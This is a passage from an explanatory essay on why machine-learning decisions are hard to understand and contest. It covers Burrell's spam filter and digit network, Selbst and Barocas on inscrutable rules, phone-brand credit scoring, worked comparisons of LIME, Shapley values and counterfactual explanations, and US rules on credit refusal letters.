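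People can also share expertise. The Houston union had more than 6,100 members and could find experts that a single teacher probably could not have afforded. Consumer advice centres and journalists offer similar help to people without a union, but they can take up only a few cases.

### Chad Markey and the residency software

AI coding assistants may be another source of technical help. Chad Markey, a student at an Ivy League medical school, applied to 82 residency programmes, the hospital posts where American doctors train, for the 2025–2026 cycle. He had good grades and at least ten published papers, but was repeatedly rejected. According to Futurism, which draws on an investigation by WIRED, he had taken three leaves of absence because of an autoimmune disease that at one point left him unable to walk for six months. His record listed these leaves as "voluntary", and he suspected that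 Cortex, the Thalamus software, was counting them against him.

According to *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, by the employment lawyer Mark Konkel (2026, republished by Mondaq), Markey then requested his data under New Hampshire's privacy law. He also used the company's patents and the AI coding tools Claude Code and GitHub Copilot to reconstruct how such a system might work. He ran 6,000 artificial applicants through the reconstruction, which strongly favoured applications that gave an accurate medical description of a leave of absence over those that said "personal reasons".

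Markey's result shows that a system built in this way would penalise vague wording, but whether Cortex did so is still unknown. Markey tested his own reconstruction, and a patent describes something a company could build, which may differ from what its customers use. Thalamus denies that it scored or ranked any applicants in that cycle. The AAMC, the medical colleges' association that runs the national application service, says that Cortex uses AI to read some application material, which is not the same as scoring it. Konkel therefore goes too far in treating Markey's result as the explanation for the rejections, as does Futurism in calling the evidence compelling.

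Futurism calls the emails Markey then sent directly to programme administrators, which brought him ten offers, "smoking guns". But a personal email attracts attention whether or not software has buried the original application, and nobody sent similar emails on behalf of applicants without a leave of absence. It is also unclear how many of the 82 programmes used Cortex. The company says about 1,500 programmes across the country use it, and only five of the 82 told WIRED that they did not.

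The case is better evidence of what coding assistants can do for an outsider. With their help, Markey got a working program and a sensible test, in which he could vary the description of a leave and see how the score changed. The journalists in Rotterdam used the same method on the city's actual model, but the assistants couldn't give Markey access to the system he wanted to test. Neither Futurism nor Konkel says how well he could program beforehand, so it is hard to tell how much of the skill came from the assistants. Futurism adds that an older worker who had just lost a job, or a single mother applying for cleaning work, would have had little chance of doing the same.

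AI assistants should help most where the operator has already disclosed something. The formula that the European court considered too complex for an ordinary customer might be useful to one who can ask an assistant to run it with one fewer missed payment. If she can't read the program the assistant writes, she has to trust the assistant, but she can test the program by entering her own data and comparing the result with the score the bureau gave her. An assistant can also explain base rates if she knows to ask. It can't tell her what a code in the records means if nobody wrote that down.

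### Code written by AI

The same tools could make the problem worse inside the institutions that build and run these systems. Much of the code in a scoring system merges records, fills in missing values and applies the threshold, rather than training the model. A programmer who writes this code by hand has to find out what the records mean. If a coding assistant writes it and the staff approve it because the tests pass, a meaningless "0" or an artificial cluster of 38-year-olds could get into the model without anyone thinking about it.

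*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, 2026) gives some support to this worry. In its experiment, 52 software developers completed tasks with a programming library they didn't know, and half of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the developers with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent. The exercise was short and the material unfamiliar, so the result is weak evidence about experienced staff who review AI-written code for a system they know well.

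People can still read AI-written code, and an AI assistant can explain it line by line. An agency with such code may therefore be better off than one whose only programmer left years ago without documenting anything. The greater danger is that the agency will lose knowledge of its own data and the ability to check a supplier's work, since it may now find that nobody at the supplier has read the code either. Before signing a contract, the agency could require the supplier to name someone who can explain how the program treats missing or unusual records, and test those explanations on a few real files.

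## How a trained model's calculation differs from human reasoning

An engineer can have a model's code, training data and weights, and know enough statistics to judge its error rate, but still be unable to explain in ordinary terms why it classified a case as it did. Burrell counts this mismatch with human reasoning as the third form of opacity. She demonstrated it with two small programs whose weights anyone running them could print.

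### A network that reads handwritten digits

One program reads handwritten digits from 0 to 9 with a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. The network receives each image as a grid of numbers that give the darkness of every pixel, so a 20-by-20 image becomes 400 numbers. The middle layer has 25 "hidden units". Each one multiplies the 400 numbers by its own weights, adds the results and converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Ten output units, one for each digit, do the same with the 25 values from the hidden units. The answer is the digit whose output unit has the highest value. A network of this size has 10,250 weights and 35 constants.

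A person explaining why a figure is a 9 might point to a closed loop with a tail. Burrell looked at pictures of the hidden units' weights and did not find one unit that responds to loops and another that responds to horizontal bars. The pictures show light and dark patches that don't match any part of a digit people have a name for. The training procedure doesn't favour loops or bars, since it only shifts the weights in whatever direction makes the answers less wrong.

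The weights also depend on chance. If all 25 hidden units began with the same weights, training would adjust them identically and the network would in effect have only one hidden unit, so the computer starts from random values. Retraining on the same images from another random start gives different weights. Some of the difference is trivial, because the units could swap places in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ ways without changing any answers. But a unit in one trained network may also have no counterpart in the other. Even if "It is a 7 because unit 14 had a high value" is true of one training run, we might learn nothing about sevens from it. The invented loan model doesn't have this problem, because logistic regression normally has one best set of weights, which training approaches from any starting point.

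People can't say how their own brains recognize a handwritten 9 either. A person asked for her reasons might mention the loop and the tail, which may not describe what happened in her head, but someone else can check whether the loop is there. Anyone can also check the network's answer by looking at the digit, so it hardly matters that the hidden units make no sense. The reasons for a prediction matter much more when a model predicts whether a loan applicant will default, because nobody can check that by looking at her.

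### A spam filter with 1,899 weights

Burrell's other program is a spam filter, and its arithmetic is as simple as the loan model's. It checks which of 1,899 words occur in a message, adds up their weights, and treats the message as spam if the total is high enough. Word order makes no difference. Training gave "our" a weight of 0.500810 towards spam and "click" a weight of 0.464474. "Nigeria" got −0.001861, which very slightly lowers the total, although many people associate the country with a well-known fraud in which a stranger promises a share of a fortune to anyone who helps to move it. The weight for "our" is about 269 times the size of the weight for "Nigeria".

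Ordinary words can therefore determine whether the filter stops a scam message. Suppose the filter starts from −0.9, adds the weight of each word, and stops any message with a total above 0 (every figure here is invented except the weight of "our"). A letter contains "our" (0.50), "please" (0.25) and "dollars" (0.30), and its remaining words add up to −0.05. The total is 0.10, so the filter stops the letter. Mentioning Nigeria would lower the total by less than 0.002. Without "please" and "dollars", the total would be −0.45 and the letter would get through.

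When Burrell deleted the mentions of money and the word "please" from a scam message, a spam filter stopped classifying it as spam. A human reader would still have recognised the type of scam from its story.

The tiny weight on "Nigeria" doesn't prove that the word is uninformative. Few messages in the training data may have contained it, or honest messages may have contained it too. Other words may also have already separated the scam messages from the rest, so "Nigeria" added no further information. A specialist who read the weight as a measure of how suspicious the word is could be badly wrong.

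### Burrell's argument

Burrell's claim is that mismatch of this sort comes with the way people build and use machine learning, and is not an accident of two programs. Her argument rests on four premises:

1. People use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write adequate rules by hand.
2. Training rewards accuracy, not intelligibility.
3. Useful accuracy requires many features acting together.
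4. People can survey only a few features at a time.

If all four are true, a model that is accurate enough to be useful will usually be beyond what a person can follow.

The claim about hand-written rules fits digits well, since nobody has a good set of rules for getting from 400 pixels to a 9. It fits spam only partly. People wrote the long list of tests in the public filter SpamAssassin, and descriptions such as "Contains an ASCII-formatted form" show roughly what each test looks for. The tests' point values are harder to understand. A test for information about leaving a mailing list adds 0.187 points in one of the filter's four standard configurations and 0.001 in the other three, and its description doesn't explain the difference. So people can write the tests themselves and still end up with numbers that no one would have chosen by reasoning. Lenders used hand-written rules long before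 machine learning, and SCHUFA's new score is a table of twelve criteria. A lender that trains a model does so because it expects better predictions, which is a weaker reason than having no alternative.

The basic training procedure rewards only accuracy, but developers can change it. For instance, they can limit the number of features or require that an extra missed payment never improves a score. Laws can give them a reason to do so. In their law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) note that American credit models appear to have stayed fairly simple, and think this is probably because lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons.

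The premise that many features act together makes two claims, that a model uses many features and that the effect of each depends on the others. The spam filter supports only the first, because although it uses many words, "our" adds 0.500810 whatever else the message contains. In the digit network, a dark pixel means almost nothing unless one knows which other pixels are dark. Decisions about people could fall anywhere between the two, and researchers still dispute how much accuracy a lender or a court would lose with a simpler model.

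People can keep only a few features in mind at once. The US Federal Reserve Board similarly said that giving a refused credit applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But people seldom need to consider the whole model at once. A message with 120 different words involves at most 120 of the spam filter's weights, and a spreadsheet can sort them so that the few that decided the result appear at the top.

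Burrell's argument is therefore strong for models like the digit network but weak for the spam filter, because anyone with a spreadsheet can work out exactly why the filter stopped each message. Yet the filter's calculation still seems to leave out the purpose of the scam, and the number of weights can't be the reason.

### Too many weights, or weights without meaning

The number of weights alone can make a model hard to understand. At 50 to a page, the filter's 1,899 weights would fill 38 pages, which a person could read in an afternoon. If the filter also had a weight for every pair of words, so that "click" could count for more next to "winner" than next to "mouse", it would need 1,899 × 1,898 / 2 = 1,802,151 more weights. Someone who read one per second for eight hours a day would need about 63 days to read them all, and would forget nearly all of them. Sets of three words would add 1.14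 billion weights.

Shrinking a model doesn't make it use concepts that people recognize. If a spam filter used only the ten words with the largest weights, a person could memorize those weights. But nothing in the filter would correspond to the idea of a scam, in which someone lies about who he is to get money. The filter would only have weights for ten words that scammers happen to use. A tax code, by contrast, is too long for anyone to keep in mind, but its provisions mostly refer to things people have names for, such as income or a dependent child, and a taxpayer can ask about the one that affects her.

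The digit network has both problems, since it has thousands of weights and its hidden units have no names. Burrell's third form of opacity covers both quantity and meaning, which makes it easy to assume that solving one problem will solve the other.

### Inscrutable and non-intuitive models

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". Their test is whether a person can simulate the model by working out in her head what result it would give for a particular input. She may be able to do this only partly. For example, she might be able to say how an extra missed payment would affect a credit score but not calculate the whole score.

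Four properties of a model affect how hard it is for a person to simulate its calculation. In a linear model, equal steps in an input always change the output by equal amounts. In a monotonic model, increasing an input always moves the output in the same direction. In a continuous model, the output has no sudden jumps. The fourth property, dimensionality, is the number of inputs. The spam filter is linear and monotonic but has many inputs, so a person can easily simulate part of its calculation but can't realistically simulate all of it.

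Selbst and Barocas call a model non-intuitive when a person can follow its rule but can't find a sensible reason for it. They repeat an example that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor published in 1980, from a credit scoring system used at the time. Applicants got 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 if they had lived there between six months and a year and five months, and 27 if they had lived there between a year and a half and three years and five months. They had to stay for seven and a half years to get back to 39. Anyone can look up their points in such a table, but it is very hard to think of a reason why a lender should trust someone less after two years at an address than after two months.

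People who face an inscrutable model need a usable description of its rules, but those who face a non-intuitive rule already have the description and want to know why the rule is what it is. Selbst and Barocas argue that most laws and technical methods address only inscrutability. They also argue that inscrutability and non-intuitiveness, rather than secrecy or the need for expertise, set machine learning apart. Taylor's example shows that neither property is entirely new, but training searches for patterns whether or not they make sense to anyone, so it should produce strange rules more often than a committee would.

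Nameless features, such as the digit network's hidden units, don't fit well into this scheme. Selbst and Barocas count them as a kind of inscrutability but mostly set them aside, because experts in credit and similar fields usually choose features that have names. That is reasonable for a loan model with "missed payments" as an input, but the same reasoning would not apply if a lender fed applicants' photographs or raw transaction records into a neural network.

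### Refusing credit by phone brand

Suppose a lender publishes its entire lending rule, which is to refuse credit to anyone who owns a particular brand of phone. The rule is not secret, and following it takes no technical skill. A refused applicant would know exactly why the lender turned her down, but she would probably be more indignant than if it had given no reason. She would object that her phone has nothing to do with whether she pays her debts.

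Berg, Burg and colleagues (2020), in *On the Rise of FinTechs*, studied 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop between October 2015 and December 2016. The shop sent the goods first and gave customers 14 days to pay. A customer who still hadn't paid after three reminders counted as a defaulter. For each purchase, the researchers had a "digital footprint" of ten facts that a website picks up automatically or when a customer registers, such as the type of device, the operating system and the email provider. For 254,819 of the purchases, they also had a credit bureau score.

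The measure of accuracy was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen customer who paid as a better risk than a randomly chosen customer who defaulted. Guessing gives 50 per cent and a perfect model gives 100.

| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Credit bureau score alone | 68.3% |
| Digital footprint alone | 69.6% |
| Both together | 73.6% |

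The ten traces predicted default slightly better than a credit score based on people's borrowing histories, and the two together predicted it better than either alone. The difference in default rates between Apple and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and customers at the 80th percentile. Customers with their own name in their email address were 30 per cent less likely to default than those without.

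Berg and colleagues found that almost all of the facts contributed and none dominated, so these figures don't mean that a one-line rule would work nearly as well. An AUC of 69.6 per cent means that the model ranks about three in ten of these pairs the wrong way round. The shop's decisions had fairly mild consequences, since a customer who couldn't buy on invoice could still pay in advance, and the debts were small and short-term. Wang (2019), in *Discussion of “On the Rise of FinTechs”*, found the evidence convincing but raised minor issues about how the sample was selected and whether the results carry over to longer loans. The shop had already refused invoices to customers with a predicted default rate above 10 per cent, so the data leave them out. Berg and colleagues think this probably makes the footprint look less useful than it is. They also report that footprints predicted later changes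 in the bureau's scores, which is indirect evidence about other kinds of credit.

Berg and colleagues cite earlier research which found that owning an Apple device was one of the best predictors of a high income, so the device in the phone rule may be standing in for income. The rule would then be what Selbst and Barocas call "unintuitive", meaning unexpected but easy to understand once someone explains it. They reserve "non-intuitive" for cases where intuition has nothing to work with. The time of day at which somebody bought a sofa is closer to non-intuitive, and Berg and colleagues admit that it is harder to relate to a customer's finances. The boundary between the two categories depends on what the reader knows, so new research can shift it.

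But the story about income doesn't justify the rule. The lender refuses a well-paid applicant with a cheap phone because other people with cheap phones earn less, when it could have asked what she earns. When the furniture shop began to use footprints, about as many customers could buy on invoice as before, but some people with low bureau scores gained access and some with middling scores and poor footprints lost it. The shop's default rate fell, which is a good reason for the shop to use footprints, but someone who lost access because of her email provider could understand all of this and still object.

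### How far intuition can judge a model

Many proposals for explaining models are based on the assumption that people can tell whether a rule is sound once they see it. Selbst and Barocas agree that this sometimes works. In their best example, Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model had learned that asthma lowered the risk. Doctors could see at once that this rule made no sense as a guide to treatment and would be dangerous to follow. Asthma patients had done better in the past because they watched their breathing, came to hospital early and got more intensive care. A hospital that relied on the model might have withdrawn that care.

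The doctors could catch the mistake because they already knew how asthma affects the lungs. Selbst and Barocas ask what the doctors would have done if the model had linked survival to skin cancer. There is no obvious reason to believe or dismiss such a link.

People also too easily make up reasons for what a model does. In another well-known case, a model that told wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background of the photographs. It seems natural that wolves would appear in snow, but it would have seemed just as natural for huskies. While writing, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow and had to look it up.

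It is hard to decide what to do with a rule that predicts well but that nobody can make sense of. Selbst and Barocas discuss a company's finding that employees who had installed a web browser other than the one supplied with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company suggested that such people make informed choices, but this explanation may only sound plausible. The technical researchers they cite would in effect keep such a rule unless an expert could see that it was wrong. The legal scholars Pauline Kim, James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich would instead treat it as illegal if it disadvantages a protected group and the employer can't explain why it works.

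For decisions about jobs and credit, putting the burden on the operator seems right, because the operator can investigate the pattern when the applicant cannot. Selbst and Barocas argue, however, that a ban on inexplicable rules could backfire, because a strange feature sometimes makes a model less discriminatory than familiar ones do.

### Documenting how developers built the model

Selbst and Barocas want operators to record how they developed a model and to make the record available, so that people don't have to rely on intuition alone. It should cover the values and constraints the developers started from, how these shaped the model, and how staff use its results, none of which is visible in the model's weights. For example, a lender that wants to maximise profit will train its model to predict something different from one that wants to avoid defaults. One bank may refuse everyone with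 a predicted default risk above 50 per cent, while a local credit union sends everyone between 40 and 60 per cent to a loan officer.

They illustrate the proposal with an imaginary lawsuit. A lender scores applicants partly by their social media data, the model rejects Black applicants more often than others, and some of them sue. Their lawyer asks the lead engineer what social media has to do with repaying a loan. If she can say only that the data show a connection, a court that insists on intuitive rules would find against the lender. But the records might show that her team had tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data reduced the racial gap. Or they might show that the team had found more intuitive features that worked as well but were very expensive to measure.

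Selbst and Barocas don't claim that either answer should win the case. Reducing a racial gap sounds like a good reason, while saving money is more doubtful. But either answer would give the court something to weigh that it couldn't have learned from the model itself. A court could examine the phone rule the same way. The lender might have compared phone brand with proof of income and found that the paperwork discouraged poorer applicants, or it might never have considered the alternative.

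In Rotterdam, a team that had to keep such records of where its data came from might have noticed the meaningless language code and the shortage of young people in the welfare model's training data. A clear picture of the model's trees would not have revealed either problem.

Because the operator writes the record, the operator can leave out alternatives it would rather not discuss, or describe a choice made for profit as one made for fairness. Selbst and Barocas suggest either publishing the record, much as American agencies publish statements on the environmental effects of their projects, or keeping it private until a lawsuit or an audit. In a lawsuit, lawyers can question the engineers under oath, which makes a false record riskier. But few people will sue over a refused invoice for a sofa, and a private record doesn't help someone who only wants to know why her phone counted against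 her. Selbst and Barocas accept that some models will still be hard to judge even after people have read the documents.

### Whether human decisions are any clearer

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) doubt the assumption behind all this, that people are better at giving reasons than models are. Their paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, reviews evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems. They worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold automated systems to an unrealistically high standard. A loan officer might sincerely tell an applicant that he rejected her because her income was too low, when in fact her accent put him off. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people ask more of algorithms because they wrongly believe that they understand how other humans decide, according to Young (2022), writing for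 the British Psychological Society.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* rejects the argument that, because opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Someone can accept the comparison with humans and still reject the conclusion, since a loan applicant who finds loan officers and models equally opaque could reasonably want better reasons from both. Courts and employers already make people write down their reasons, answer questions and submit to appeals because they don't trust unexplained judgement.

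Even if people and models are equally opaque, they can be opaque in different ways. Someone who reads a scam message can't report what her neurons did, but she can say "this is the trick where a stranger needs help moving a fortune", and others can read the message and check. They can also guess what would fool her, such as a more believable story. Few people would guess that deleting "please" and the mentions of money would get a message past Burrell's filter. People who supervise human staff have a lifetime's experience of human mistakes, but much less experience of the mistakes models make.

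Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, go further and argue that algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people in two kinds of situation. Scale seems a good reason for this double standard. A prejudiced loan officer harms only the applicants he sees, and they can try another branch, whereas a bad weight in the bank's model affects every applicant at every branch until somebody finds it.

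Models do have a large advantage over people, which is that an outsider who has the model can rerun it with one fact changed, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. Nobody can do that with a caseworker. An operator that lets outsiders run such tests can therefore offer better evidence about discrimination than a department of well-meaning staff. Zerilli and colleagues are right that a bank shouldn't have to give up a model merely because nobody can follow its every step, if the alternative is an officer whose reasoning nobody can fully follow either. But that doesn't excuse the bank from providing what it easily could, including test results and its reasons for choosing the model's features.

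## Explanations produced after the decision

A bank that can't follow its model's calculation can still run the model as often as it likes, and post hoc explanations depend on this. A separate program varies the facts about an applicant, records how the score changes, and uses the results to explain the decision. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) points out that such explanations describe how a model behaved, not how it works inside.

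A tiny model makes it possible to compare these explanations with the truth. Suppose a bank estimates the risk of default as

risk = 0.05 + 0.10A + 0.10B + 0.30AB

where A is 1 if the applicant has recently missed a payment and B is 1 if she has recently moved house. Otherwise they are 0. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 0.20.

| Missed payment | Recent move | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
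| No | No | 0.05 | Lend |
| Yes | No | 0.15 | Lend |
| No | Yes | 0.15 | Lend |
| Yes | Yes | 0.55 | Refuse |

The last term in the formula is an interaction, which adds 0.30 only when both facts are true of the applicant. Both are true of the applicant in this example, so the bank refuses her.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. To explain a decision about an applicant, the program creates variations of her data and runs the model on each, giving more importance to those closest to the original. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and presents the weights as the reasons for the decision.

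There are only four possible people here. If the applicant has a weight of 1, the two people who differ from her in one fact have a weight of ½ each, and the person who differs in both has a weight of ¼, the best-fitting sum is about −0.08 + 0.30A + 0.30B. LIME's explanation is therefore that the missed payment and the move each added 0.30 to her risk.

The simple sum only approximates the real model. It puts the applicant's risk at 0.52 instead of 0.55. It puts her risk without the missed payment at 0.22, which is above the cut-off, so she would conclude that the bank would have refused her anyway. The real model puts that risk at 0.15, which is below the cut-off, so the bank would have lent her the money.

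The weights also depend on how much each of the four people counts, a setting the applicant never sees. If all four count equally, each fact gets a weight of 0.25. If the people who differ from her count for almost nothing, and the one who differs in both facts counts least, each fact gets nearly 0.40. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how many cases it covers and how accurate it is. They compare such approximations to Newton's physics, which serves engineers well as long as they know its limits, but a refused applicant usually doesn't know the limits of her explanation.

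### Shapley values

In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Researchers later applied it to models by treating the features as the members and the score as the winnings. The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017.

The method needs a baseline, meaning a person to compare the applicant with. It starts from the baseline person's facts and replaces them one at a time with the applicant's. Each feature gets credit for the change in the score when its turn comes. Because the credit depends on the order, the method averages over all possible orders. For feature i out of n features, the value is

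φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs through every group of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in the group. v(S) is the score of someone who has the applicant's values for the features in S and the baseline person's values for the rest. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

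Two features can be added in only two orders. The starting point is a person with neither a missed payment nor a recent move. The missed payment adds 0.10 if it comes first (from 0.05 to 0.15) and 0.40 if it comes second (from 0.15 to 0.55), so its value is the average, 0.25. The recent move also gets 0.25, and the two values add up to the whole difference between 0.05 and 0.55.

If the baseline is instead a person who has also moved but hasn't missed a payment, the difference in risk is 0.40. All of it is attributed to the missed payment and none to the move, because both people have moved.

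In practice, SHAP programs usually average over many baseline people. Suppose that 60 per cent of the comparison group have neither problem, 30 per cent have only moved and 10 per cent have only missed a payment. The missed payment then gets 0.27 and the move 0.19. The formula treats the two facts the same way, and the missed payment gets the larger share only because it is rarer in the comparison group.

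When a model has many features, programs can't try every group of them. SCHUFA's old score had more than 250 criteria, which would make about 1.8 × 10⁷⁵ groups. So programs estimate the values from a sample or use shortcuts that work for particular types of model.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to the applicant's facts that would have altered the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without having to explain the model's internal workings. The program looks for the set of facts x′ that is closest to the applicant's facts x while having a risk of 0.20 or less.

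The example has two such sets. The risk would have been 0.15 without either the missed payment or the move, so removing just one of them would have been enough. Unlike LIME's weights, these statements are exactly true of the model, and anyone with access to it can check each one by running the model once.

"Smallest" is harder to define when the features have different units. In the three-feature loan model described earlier, the applicant would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment or with £16,000 more in income. Which change is smaller depends on how many pounds the program treats as equal to one missed payment, and somebody has to choose that number. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) notes that most programs also return a close alternative without proving that it is the closest.

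A counterfactual can also be useless as advice. Górski mentions an applicant who could get credit if she were 50 instead of 55. She can't change her age, but she might be able to cancel some credit cards. Programs designed to give advice therefore search only for changes a person can make.

### Four answers about one refusal

| Explanation | Missed payment | Recent move |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, with the importance set as above | 0.30 | 0.30 |
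| Shapley, compared with someone who has neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shapley, compared with someone who has also moved | 0.40 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | Removing it would suffice | Removing it would suffice |

The explanations in this table are all accurate, except that LIME's is an approximation. They differ because they answer different questions. If the applicant asks why the bank refused her but lent to her neighbour, who moved in the same week as she did, the answer is the missed payment. If she compares herself with her sister, who missed a payment but has lived in the same house for years, the answer is the move. Mittelstadt and colleagues draw on research in philosophy and psychology to argue that people seeking everyday explanations usually ask why one thing happened instead of another.

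An explanation can mislead when the bank chooses whom to compare the applicant with and doesn't disclose that choice. For example, a bank that would rather not discuss its use of addresses could compare every applicant with people who have recently moved. Its explanations would then never mention moving house to applicants who had just moved, even though every number in them would be correct.

### How reliable the methods are

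For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on real datasets. The methods often disagreed about which features mattered most, and sometimes about whether a feature raised or lowered the model's score. The data scientists mostly settled such disagreements by rules of thumb, such as trusting the method they knew best. Disagreement doesn't prove that any method is wrong, but it lets an operator choose the explanation it prefers.

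An operator can also deliberately design a model to produce misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both test a model on made-up people, many of whom don't look like real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues exploited this by building a classifier that recognised the made-up cases and used harmless features to classify them, but classified real people by race. The explanations often left race out and attributed the decisions to harmless features. An auditor would have caught this by testing the classifier on real records and changing only the race.

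Attribution values can mislead people about what would happen if they changed something, even when the operator is honest and calculates the values perfectly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* for methods that are complete and linear, such as Shapley values. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline, and linear if the values for a sum of two models are the sums of the values for each. For sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, using these values to predict whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the score can be no better than guessing at random.

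A model whose only feature is income shows why. Suppose an applicant earns 30,000 and has a risk of 0.40, while the baseline person earns 50,000 and has a risk of 0.10. Completeness requires the method to attribute the whole difference, 0.30, to income. Income would get the same value whether the risk falls steadily as income rises or climbs to 0.45 at 31,000 before falling. In the second case, a small pay rise would increase the applicant's risk, but she couldn't tell this from the value of 0.30.

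The theorem concerns what the values guarantee for every model in a flexible class, so it doesn't show that they usually mislead. A bank that requires its model never to penalise extra income, for example, has ruled out the second model. The simple remedy Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to decide exactly what you want to know and then run the model on the relevant cases. Someone who wants to know the effect of a pay rise of 1,000 can ask for the model's score at an income of 31,000.

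### Whether an explanation helps to overturn a decision

An applicant who thinks the bank has misjudged her wants grounds for reversing the decision, so advice on improving her score is of little use to her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (August 2026) connects this with the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's defence of a right to explanation. On the paper's reading, Vredenburgh bases that right on people's ability to speak up for themselves in an informed way, and contesting decisions is central to that ability.

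Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that the standard methods give an applicant much useful information. In their example, LIME's output indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances, which she finds absurd. They prove that if she is right, and LIME's weighted sum fits the model closely enough, the model's estimate is wrong somewhere near her case. But it might be wrong about a made-up person who wants a slightly larger loan and right about her.

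A counterfactual that seems arbitrary also doesn't show that the decision it explains was wrong. If a bank refused one applicant but would have lent to a nearly identical one, and the two should be treated alike, then one of the decisions is wrong, but it may be the decision to lend. Sometimes the two should be treated differently. Applicants aged 17 and 18 may differ only in age, but a bank has good reason to lend only to the 18-year-old, who can legally sign the contract.

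These proofs set a high standard for the applicant, because a complaint can succeed without showing that the decision was wrong. Evidence of an error in a case similar to hers could persuade a bank or a regulator to review the decision, but it isn't a reason to reverse it. Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that would justify a reversal.

One ground for contesting a decision is false data. If the applicant can prove that she never missed the payment, and the corrected facts would give a risk of 0.15, then the bank should reverse the decision by its own standards. Like Glenn Rodríguez with his COMPAS form, she can find out what risk the corrected facts would give only if she can run the model on a few sets of facts she chooses. Another ground is evidence the model never considered, such as the drafts and notes of a student whom a program accuses of cheating.

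The remaining kind comes from the random choices in training. Suppose a bank trains 100 models that differ only in their random starts and perform about equally well, but 65 would refuse the applicant and 35 would accept her. The bank has no good reason to prefer the one it happened to use. According to a theorem in the paper, a model picked at random from this group has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her. If the available facts justify refusing her, the 35 models that accept her are wrong and her refusal was correct, so the theorem does not imply a 35 per cent chance that her refusal was wrong. She can still fairly object that the decision depended on random choices in training.

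*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes much further, claiming that post hoc explanations can't support a real challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning that produced the output. This is too strong. The objection is fair for LIME, whose simple sum may fit the model badly, and the paper is right that such an explanation can change a lot when the applicant's facts change a little. But "without the missed payment, the risk would have been 0.15" is a fact about the bank's own model, and an applicant whose record wrongly shows a missed payment could use this fact to win a challenge.

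Lawyers haven't settled on a method either. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) reports that legal scholars' opinions of several technical explanations of automated decisions ranged from sceptical to optimistic. The researchers could not say that any one method complied with the European data protection rules. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by how well their properties match the duties in the EU's AI Act. The ranking can help a company choose a method, but it can't show that a court would accept the result.

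### Refusal letters in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must state the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

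The official commentary on the regulation describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

The two comparisons can produce different letters. For example, the applicant in the earlier loan model had missed two payments, earned 30,000 and had lived at her address for one year. The averages below are invented, and a higher number means more risk.

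| Factor | Her contribution | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, just accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.40 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Income | −1.20 | −1.80 | 0.60 | −1.30 | 0.10 |
| Years at address | −0.10 | −0.60 | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.15 |

A lender that gives two reasons would name missed payments and income under one method, and missed payments and time at the address under the other. Either letter would be acceptable. When the score is a plain sum, these gaps are its Shapley values, with the average person in each group as the baseline. American lenders were therefore choosing baselines long before anyone applied Shapley values to machine learning.

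Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't true when factors interact. In the example with a risk of 0.55, a missed payment adds 0.10 for someone who hasn't moved and 0.40 for someone who has. The lender's letter could accurately name both facts as principal reasons, but the applicant wouldn't learn that either fact alone would have been harmless. The commentary doesn't require the lender to tell her, since a creditor need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant.

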